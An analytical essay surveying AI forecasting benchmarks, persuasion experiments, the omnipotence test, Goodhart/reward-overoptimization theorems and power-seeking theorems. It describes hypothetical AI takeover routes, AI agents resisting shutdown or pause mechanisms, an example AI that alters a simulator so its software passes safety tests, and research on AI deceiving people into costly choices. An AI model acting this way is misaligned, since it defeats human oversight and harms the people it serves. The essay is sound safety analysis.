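In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid, and that people already perform close to that limit. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially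 if those people work in teams with simple software. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes predictions in the essay about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

The best human forecasters are "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with them on two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated records, such as share prices. "Market" questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events, and often concern something that has never happened before. When the test began in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

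Superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI on market questions in spring 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Forecasters' accuracy is usually measured by the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.2², or 0.04, if it happens. The superforecasters averaged about 0.039, and the best AI 0.059.

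By July this gap had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still do at least this badly against them by chance about 41 percent of the time. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no earlier system had done.

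The comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company reports the complaint that with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, found that no claim of parity had yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out chance or leaked answers.

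*The copier line* compares the entrants with someone who just copies the market price. On ForecastBench's scale, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, the copier would score 70.93 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher, and Cassi's system 5.67 points higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once the analysis allowed for the number of entries.

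A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team lost by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

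Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. A year before publishing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus tournament, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought it was close to the best humans. Alexander goes further in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) and believes a company founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. That result may be unrepresentative, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them.

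So far, AI has caught up with trained forecasters without clearly passing them, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If human experts are near the limit, AI scores should level off about where they are now; otherwise, they should keep rising. A few more seasons of live contests may be enough to tell. Even without passing the best people, AI could change what a planner can do, because there are few superforecasters, while copies of one AI system can work on thousands of questions at once.

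### Changing people's minds

The largest experiments on persuasion do not quite test the other half of the prediction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved across 707 issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The most effective approach was to supply a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

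This is evidence that AI can influence people, but it gives little support to the idea of a sentence designed for one particular brain. Participants also gave up nothing by changing their opinions, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised in earlier tests. In one of those, the greatest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz for money while either a language model or another person, who was paid for succeeding, tried to talk them into particular answers. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders, even when it argued for wrong answers that reduced people's earnings. But the quiz-takers did not know they were acting against their interests, and the human persuaders were not trained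 professionals. The experiment shows that AI can deceive people into choices that earn them less money, but it leaves open whether AI could talk a guard into knowingly opening the box.

### Takeover without foresight

The story of the fatal remark fails the test for arguments about risk, even if the AI's capability is unbounded. The chain of events passes through weather, crowds and brains, and more intelligence cannot supply information that the AI never had. Any plan that requires one early action to have an exact effect years later, with no chance to correct it, fails for the same reason. A superintelligence that had to discover new physics without doing experiments would face a similar problem.

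Other takeover stories do not depend on such predictions. Engineers design computers to do the same thing every time, so an AI that wanted to break into a bank could practise on a copy of the bank's software until an attack worked. A takeover by a very large population of AI systems would depend more on their numbers than on foresight. Even the escape at the end of *That Alien Message* relies on feedback. Its humans think so much faster than the aliens that they have a long time to study each reply before choosing their next move.

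An AI that needed human help could rely on averages as well. If one person in a hundred would agree to mix some chemicals for money, an AI that asked a thousand people could expect about ten to say yes, without knowing which ten. But any of the other 990 or so might report the strange request.

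## Would an AI be safe if it could do anything? The omnipotence test

An AI that cannot foresee the distant results of a remark is less dangerous than one that can, but Yudkowsky thinks designers should not rely on such limits. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks them to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any possible outcome just by choosing it. If its program would then cause a disaster, they should treat this as a bug and fix it, even if they never expect the AI to have such power.

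Arbital compares the bug to a fault in a rocket's software that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the fault even if the next such alignment were a century away. A program that fails in one strange case is handling some more general case wrongly, and the same mistake could show up elsewhere.

### A rule for designers

The reasoning behind the test has roughly these steps:

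1. Nobody can be very confident about how much an advanced AI will come to know or be able to do, or how quickly.
2. If an AI would cause a disaster with unlimited knowledge and power, its safety depends on its lacking some knowledge or power.
3. Designers should not stake safety on something they cannot be very confident about if they have an alternative.
4. They have an alternative, which is to write a program that would do no harm, or would stop, however much it knew or could do.
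5. So designers should fix any AI that would cause a disaster with unlimited knowledge and power.

The conclusion is a rule for designing AI, not a prediction that an AI will become omnipotent, so evidence that real systems will always have limits does not refute it.

Step 4 is the most open to doubt, and Arbital supports it with examples. Overseers who watch an AI for sudden gains in ability, ready to press a pause button, can stop it only if they react faster than it improves. An AI that detects its own new abilities and pauses until people approve them would be safer. Similarly, a list of forbidden plans can't block a plan that nobody has thought of, but an AI restricted to a list of permitted plans would ignore that plan until somebody added it. An AI that pauses can pass the test even if nobody knows how to use unlimited power safely. Arbital would still put the computer in a cage that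 blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

### If omnipotence is impossible

"If this AI were omnipotent, it would cause a disaster" may have an impossible condition, and philosophers disagree about how to judge such sentences. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, describe the standard account of conditionals with the example "If it hadn't snowed last night, John's train wouldn't have been late." This is true if the train is on time in all the possible worlds most like ours except that it didn't snow. When the condition is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there is none where the rest of the sentence is false. The sentence is therefore automatically true, and so is the one with the opposite conclusion. If omnipotence is impossible, then on this account it is true of every AI both that it would cause a disaster if it were omnipotent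 and that it wouldn't, so designers couldn't use the test to tell safe AIs from unsafe ones.

This objection applies only if the condition is impossible in the strictest sense. On the usual view, some possible worlds have different laws of physics, so an AI that broke our laws would not be strictly impossible. Arbital's test also requires power only over *possible* outcomes, which excludes making a stone too heavy for its omnipotent maker to lift. The assumption that the AI knows every fact is harder to defend, because a computer with finite memory could not store them all, and Grim argued that nothing could know every truth.

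Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, accepts that all conditionals with impossible conditions are true. In a well-known example, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle, which is impossible. Most people would say that if he had done so, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Williamson thinks that "they would have cared" is also true, and that it looks false because we judge such sentences by a rule of thumb that sometimes misleads us. Williamson adds that such a sentence can be informative even though it is automatically true. But designers need the omnipotence test to give different answers for safe and dangerous AIs, and on this view it cannot.

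Berto and colleagues defend the common-sense answer by adding impossible worlds to the standard account. In the relevant impossible worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, the children still know nothing about it. The test could then give different answers for different AIs. But they allow almost anything in an impossible world, so statements can be true there even when something that follows from them is false. To predict what a program would do in such a world, a designer would have to assume that the program still worked as usual.

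Mathematicians can reason usefully from impossible conditions. Suppose there were a largest prime number, *p*. Multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to *p* together and add 1. The result would be prime, because dividing it by any number from 2 to *p* leaves a remainder of 1, but it would also be larger than *p*. This contradiction proves that there is no largest prime. Similarly, a designer who proved both that an omnipotent AI would cause a disaster and that it wouldn't would learn that an AI could not be omnipotent, but nothing about whether to switch on the actual AI.

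### Any finite increase

Designers can avoid the problem by asking what their AI would do with ten times as many options as it has now, a thousand times as many, or any other finite increase in options and knowledge. The reasoning still works because, if any of these increases would lead to disaster, the AI's safety depends on that increase not happening.

The finite version can also reveal dangers that the original misses. An AI whose only goal is to deliver parcels on time could, if omnipotent, make every parcel appear on the right doorstep, and would have no reason to interfere with anybody. With great but limited power, it might take over a city's traffic lights to clear the road for its vans, delaying ambulances. Like Norton's infinite cylinder, the omnipotent AI differs from the very powerful ones that lead up to it.

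An AI that is safe in the conditions where people will use it may not need to pass either version of the test. Engineers make lift cables several times stronger than necessary and post a maximum load, rather than designing lifts to carry unlimited weight. In a discussion below the Arbital entry, a commenter called Paul makes a similar point about an AI built from several parts, one of which might become far more capable than the others. Paul does not expect large differences to go unnoticed, and thinks people can say "relatively precisely" how large a difference is safe. The reply is that the AI should still detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then restrain that part or shut down. This is a good reason to add a safeguard that takes little effort, but it does not show that every AI must be safe with any amount of power.

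Unlike the load on a lift, however, the abilities of AI are growing quickly and its computing costs are falling, so a designer who relies on a limit has to keep checking that it still holds. The case for the omnipotence test still holds if we replace omnipotence with unbounded capability, but it is weaker for a particular AI, because someone then has to explain why that AI might reach a level at which its program becomes dangerous.

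### Trading away what nobody measured

The test matters most if a slightly wrong goal is harmless in a weak AI but disastrous in a powerful one. Developers usually give an AI a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. One example is the reward signal that an ideal agent might seize. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

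Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about goals that leave something out. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owner cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. These four compete for limited space and attention, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The owner settles for telling an AI to maximize revenue plus engagement. With made-up starting amounts, the site might develop like this:

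| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (first two) | True value (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The AI helps at first, because the site began with very little revenue or engagement. Later it gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for small gains in revenue and engagement. It has no reason to stop while any diversity or well-being is left to trade away.

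The theorem covers any number of things that people care about, as long as the proxy leaves out at least one. It assumes that people always prefer more of each, that all of them draw on a common budget, and that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, the possible states that are at least as good as any given level form a *compact* set.) It also assumes that the AI pursues the same proxy for ever and gets as close to the maximum as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the AI will then eventually push people's welfare below any given level, provided that something the proxy omits can fall far enough.

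That last condition makes a large difference. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so the site ends up only slightly worse than it began. Suppose instead that earning revenue *r* uses *r*² units of a budget of 100, and well-being is whatever remains, even if that is negative. Well-being is then 0 at a revenue of 10, −300 at 20, and −1,500 at 40. A proxy objective is therefore much more dangerous when it omits something like human survival than when it omits the variety of videos on a website.

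The theorem does not require a maximally capable AI, because an AI can do harm without reaching the maximum proxy score. In the table, any site with a proxy score above 14, about 99 percent of the maximum, is worse than the original one. Similarly, in the general proof, each level of welfare has a finite proxy score beyond which people must be below that level. However, a real AI might never get close enough to the maximum for the theorem to apply.

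Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. An AI could leave unchanged everything that its proxy omits, though this is hard to arrange when nobody has a complete list of what is omitted. Or people could update the proxy regularly. The website's owner, for example, would add diversity and well-being once the site reached the second row. In their model, combining the remedies leads to the best possible outcome. But people can only update the proxy if the AI lets them and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. An omnipotent AI that did everything at once would leave them no time.

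*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a much smaller error than leaving out half of what people care about is enough to make an agent fail. The agent can stay in a state that is useful only as a means, or go on to its real goal, which gives a large reward but commits it to a very long wait afterwards. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of the goal's reward for each step spent in the useful state. Suppose the goal is worth 100, each attempt takes 1,000 steps, and nothing else gives a reward. Pursuing the goal then earns an average of 0.1 per step, while staying put earns 5, so the agent never pursues the goal. Similarly, a miser who values money slightly for its own sake might never spend any. The agent must plan well to make this mistake, but it does not need much power.

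### A peak, then a decline

In experiments with language models, performance has started to fall long before optimization reaches any limit. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a language model to write answers that score well. Because it was too expensive to keep asking people, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues then selected answers with high proxy scores and checked how the gold model scored them.

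One method is to write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the resulting behaviour is from the original model's, is then log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of this number, the gold score improves by about

*d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The improvement grows until *d* = α/2β, then shrinks. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, it would be best to choose from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 200 billion would be no better than taking the first answer, if the formula still held at that scale. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. When they trained the model with rewards instead, the gold score again rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in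 Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this second curve also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

This decline did not depend on a more capable language model. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Better proxies and more data did help. The comparison covers only two models, both small by today's standards, but it suggests that the decline depends on how hard someone optimizes a flawed proxy rather than on how capable the AI is. The harm was also mild, since the AI only wrote worse answers.

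### When rare errors matter most

Developers often try to prevent this decline by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works may depend on how rare large errors in the proxy are. They treat the proxy score as the true value of an answer plus an error. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

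Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/*x*² chance of exceeding *x* points. One answer in a trillion then has an error of more than a million points. A model that learned to give such an answer once in a thousand times would raise its average score by about 1,000 points or more. Its divergence from the original model would be only about 0.02, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers. If errors were instead light-tailed, with the chance halving for each extra point, the same approach would require a divergence of nearly 700, and the penalty on divergence would make it pointless.

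Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while staying as close as you like to the original model and giving answers no better than the original's. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and there is no limit on how good answers can be, then relaxing the penalty for departing from the original makes the answers' true value grow without limit. So strongly optimizing an imperfect goal does not always lead to bad results.

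Even the bad case is less dramatic than the title suggests, because "catastrophic" here means no better than before optimization. Strictly speaking, a real reward model cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because it accepts only finitely many texts of limited length, so its errors have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count errors as heavy-tailed in practice if they get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the available range. They tested two public reward models, which appeared to be light-tailed. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to true value, and they warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

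### How much information does a safe goal need?

In the more recent *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much people would have to tell an AI about what they want. They consider goals that depend only on outcomes, not on how the AI brings them about. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for a power grid and scores higher when there are fewer outages. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the AI makes the equipment less sensitive. It then alters a simulator so that its software still passes the safety tests. People could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they could not list every possible trick in advance.

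Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a safe goal must contain at least *D*/*a* bits of information about what people want. *D* measures how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome, and *a* is the greatest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome people might name. If *D* were 10 bits and *a* were one in a million, people would have to supply at least 10 million bits. They would need so many because most of the outcomes they named would be unattainable, and the AI would need acceptable alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that people might have to describe millions or billions.

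The proof assumes that the AI can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. This is unrealistic, since a blackout on Tuesday is about as bad as one on Wednesday. A second version of the theorem lets the AI generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People generalize much more widely. Someone who knows why a blackout is bad for a hospital can work out that a water shortage would be too. A real AI that could do the same might need far less information than the theorem requires.

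The AI in the theorem also knows its environment and chooses the best possible plan for its goal, so the result does not identify a finite level of capability at which the danger begins. Marklund and colleagues do show that less optimization can be better. Under their "Goldilocks' Law", even a goal that contains very little information can do some good if people sufficiently limit how hard the AI pursues it.

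Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the best achievable performance depends on the amount of feedback. They repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The greatest improvement grew roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence from the original model. Feedback therefore has rapidly diminishing returns. When *M* is the limiting factor, doubling the improvement means raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. In their theory, a more powerful optimizer cannot get around this limit, because the comparisons do not contain the information it would need.

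But in this theory, strong optimization need not do harm. If the proxy is the best estimate of true value given the comparisons, an AI that maximizes it gets, on average, the true value it expects. True value then levels off instead of declining.

Aouad and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than Marklund and colleagues partly because they make a different assumption about the world. They assume that an answer nobody has rated is, on average, as good as the original model's usual answer. Marklund and colleagues assume that the present state of the world is far better than most outcomes a capable AI could bring about, just as a working power grid is better than most other arrangements of its parts. The first assumption suits an AI that can only choose between ordinary answers, but the second becomes more plausible as an AI gains the power to rearrange more of the world.

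The claim that a slightly wrong goal becomes disastrous under strong optimization is therefore weaker. It can hold without maximal power, but only if the goal is wrong about something important that could get much worse and people fail to correct the AI in time.

### Does harm grow with power?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use a related premise to argue that work on making AI safe could make things worse. The premise, which they call "Getting Worse", is that the more powerful we expect an AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher, so she would fall further. They argue that an AI is likewise certain to fail eventually, and that safety measures that postpone the first failure let it become more powerful beforehand.

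Their main support for this premise is that causing damage takes less precision than preventing it. Preventing damage is like hitting the centre of a dartboard, while even a random use of great power would do a lot of damage. Marklund and colleagues seem to disagree, since they describe random behaviour as safe. A robot that moved its joints at random, for example, would fall over and lie on the floor. But choosing movements at random is different from choosing results at random. An AI that picked a random state of the world and could bring it about would be very dangerous, but it would need great skill to do so.

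The harm from a failure also depends on the safeguards around the AI. Suppose that an AI without safety measures would fail at a power of 10 and do 10 units of damage. With them, it would fail at a power of 100, but the measures would also prevent 95 percent of the damage, leaving 5 units. The later failure would be less harmful even though the AI was ten times as powerful. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can happen. Handles would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. They doubt that such protection can keep up with AI, because it depends on fallible people and machines, and because repairing damage is harder than causing it, just as canceling out a ripple in a pond is much harder than making one. These are good reasons to expect imperfect protection, but they don't show that expected harm always rises with power.

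The premise does not require power or harm to be unlimited. Harm could stop growing at some level of power, just as climbing higher makes no difference once any fall would be fatal. Cappelen and colleagues think AI may have no such point, because an AI that could kill everyone might instead keep people alive and torture them. But even if extinction is the worst that can happen, their argument could still apply to AI that is not yet powerful enough to cause it. The premise is weaker for such AI because it becomes a claim about how particular systems fail and what protects people when they do. An AI that reliably paused whenever it gained an unapproved ability, as Arbital recommends, would be an exception, but only while its pausing mechanism worked.

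## Theorems that say AI agents will seek power

An AI that pauses on command is safe only while it leaves the pausing mechanism alone, and many goals would give it a reason to interfere. For example, a machine can't fetch coffee or make paperclips while it is off. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means are useful for almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argued that these would make agents more likely to succeed across many goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Many later writers treat all five as forms of power.

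Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* adds that the claim holds more strongly as agents get better at pursuing their goals. Two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to odd solutions. Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case, in which a machine turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics reply that such fears come from treating machines like people.

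### Most rewards favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify this dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the world has finitely many states, and the agent's actions move it between states. Each state has a reward, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can over time. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

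Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down or stay on and settle in one of *n* other states, and it cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the *n* + 1 final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That is one in ten if there are nine alternatives and one in a thousand if there are 999.

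The theorem does not require random rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state makes that other state best. So of all the ways to shuffle the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove this for agents patient enough to care only about their long-run average reward. They prove a similar result for less patient agents, but only where the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after the other.

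In these theorems, the power of a state is the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over many possible goals and leaving out the reward for the state it is already in. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two random rewards. With *n* places to choose from, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1). This measure has a maximum, which an agent reaches if it can move to any state in a single step and stay there.

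Optimal agents do not always seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The first action is best for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

How much power an agent has can also depend on what it knows. Some choice of numbers will win next week's lottery, so an optimal agent has the power to win it, but it would be odd to say that you or I do. Turner and colleagues therefore also measure power by the best plan an agent knows about. In their example, going left leads to two final states that are easy to find, while going right leads to one that is easy to find and two more that can be reached only through two of 10^(10^10) possible actions. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but any realistic agent has more power on the left, so using the optimal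 agent to predict which way a real one would go gives the wrong direction.

The paper cautions that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Its lead author, Turner, drew stronger conclusions in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 percent.

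### Agents that choose badly, or at random

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent need not be optimal to tend to seek power. The paper considers any way of making decisions that has an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A decision-maker is *retargetable* from one group of outcomes, A, to another, B, if changing the setting can redirect its choices from A to B. If each setting that favours A can be shuffled in *n* ways that favour B, and no two of the resulting settings are the same, even when they come from different A-settings, then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A.

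Their example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player might be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The ghost is worth 10 in two of them, so an agent that picks the best outcome chooses fruit in the other four. An agent that picks the worst outcome also chooses fruit in four of the six, because the ghost is worth 0 in only two. The theorem also covers agents that settle for anything good enough, and agents that choose good outcomes more often than bad ones. It does not cover an agent that heads for the ghost whatever the values are.

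It covers one more kind of agent, which draws *k* outcomes at random and brings about the best of them. Let there again be one shutdown outcome and nine others, and let the agent draw from all ten, with repeats allowed. The chance that it chooses shutdown is as follows:

| Outcomes drawn (*k*) | If shutdown is its best outcome | If shutdown is its worst outcome | Averaged over random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
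| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | less than one in a billion | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | practically zero | 10% |

The last column never changes because, with random goals, no outcome has an advantage over any other. An agent with *k* = 1 ignores its goal and in effect picks one of the ten outcomes at random, yet it avoids shutdown nine times out of ten, as often as an optimal agent does. The result therefore requires no skill at choosing, but that also makes it weaker evidence of power-seeking than it seems. The 90 percent comes from our having listed nine outcomes in one group and one in the other.

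Skill does change how closely the agent's behaviour follows its goal. If a very capable agent wants to shut down, it almost certainly will. Someone who knows anything about an agent's goal should therefore use that knowledge instead of the average, and the knowledge is more useful when the agent is more capable.

Even the agent with *k* = 1 can bring about whichever outcome it draws. Turner and Tadepalli show why this ability matters with an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge. The learning algorithm DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so changing its rewards could not make it go to another. A better algorithm might stay in the first room because its rewards favour the key there over a sword elsewhere. If the two rewards were swapped, it would leave to fetch the sword.

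Turner and Tadepalli suggest that AI agents were not yet dangerous in this way because they could not learn the complicated series of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. This claim involves a threshold of capability, not maximal capability. They also caution that rewards shape an AI during training without necessarily becoming its goal, so shuffling the rewards might not shuffle the trained system's goals.

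### Power as a choice of lotteries

Results that rest on counting outcomes depend on how someone listed the outcomes. The philosopher Christian Tarsney avoids this problem, at least in the simplest cases, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The paper describes an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent's power at any point is the set of lotteries it can still choose from.

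Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes its expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He assumes very little about its goals, only that we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another, that we cannot rule out any pattern of preferences, and that it is not indifferent between all outcomes.

One position gives more power than another by *inclusion* if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one position lets an agent turn a garden into a pond or a lawn, and a stronger position also lets it choose an orchard. An agent that likes orchards best will take the stronger position. Any other agent does equally well in either position, so it may as well toss a coin. If there are no ties between the three outcomes, an agent with unknown goals takes the stronger position two times out of three. Tarsney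 proves that when power increases by inclusion, the agent is always more likely to choose the stronger position.

*Interiority* is more demanding, because the stronger position has to extend the weaker one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes, and in the weaker position the agent can set their probabilities as it likes, as long as each is at least 20 percent. In the stronger position the minimum is 10 percent, so the agent can give its favourite outcome a probability of 80 percent instead of 60. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better in the stronger position, so an agent with unknown goals is practically certain to choose it.

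Several items on Bostrom's list fit this scheme. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent can roughly reproduce it by doing nothing, so surviving gives the agent at least the same options. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so it never loses a lottery by receiving it. I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Money and computing power come close to interiority if they help with every goal, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealization.

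The main difficulty is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. An AI that spends a year acquiring computers can no longer spend that year on anything else, so neither choice leaves open every possibility that the other does.

### Why no ranking covers every case

Tarsney proves that no score for power can rank every pair of positions by which one an unknown agent would probably choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position, Veto, lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another, Boost, lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, so that its favourite has a 1/4 chance and the others have 1/12 each.

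An easygoing agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 prefers Veto (expected value 1) to Boost (11/12). A fussy agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers Boost (1/4) to Veto (1/9). So what an unknown agent will probably choose depends on whether easygoing or fussy agents are more common, which we cannot determine if we know nothing about agents' goals. A score that ranked either position higher would be wrong about some population of agents.

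The problem of comparing a being that can boil the sea with one that can light a lamp limits both how we can define power and what we can predict from it. Any ranking of power must either leave some pairs unranked or sometimes fail to predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

### Absolute power and nearly absolute power

There is still a highest position, which Tarsney calls *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. The lotteries available from this position include those available from every other, so no agent could prefer a different position for what it could achieve there. Tarsney calls absolute power an idealization that is very unlikely to occur and may be impossible, for example if we describe outcomes in enough detail.

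The idealization is harmless here, because an agent's expected utility changes only slightly when its set of lotteries changes slightly. If the value of outcomes runs from 0 to 1, an agent with absolute power can expect 1, and an agent that can bring about whatever it chooses with 99 percent probability can expect at least 0.99. Absolute power is therefore a good guide to nearly absolute power, just as Norton's infinite cylinder is a good guide to long capsules. How close to absolute the power must be still depends on the agent, since one that dreaded a single outcome above all others might refuse a position that brought a 1 percent chance of it.

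But an agent that would greatly value nearly absolute power need not try to get it. Suppose success is worth almost 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent can expect 0.4 if it leaves things as they are. It should try only if its chance of success is above about 40 percent. If strong rivals reduce that chance to 2 percent, trying makes sense only for agents that can otherwise expect less than about 0.02.

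Tarsney's conclusion depends on whether a future AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If it does, most goals will make that power tempting, unless the AI's prospects are already very good or the attempt would require large sacrifices. If AI systems live among many rivals, as people do now, even the most powerful of them cannot hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power is then risky and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, Tarsney thinks, instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about what AI will do. The prediction that AI will seek power is therefore strong only with a further assumption about the balance of power. Whether an AI could gain nearly absolute power depends on its numbers and resources as well as its intelligence.

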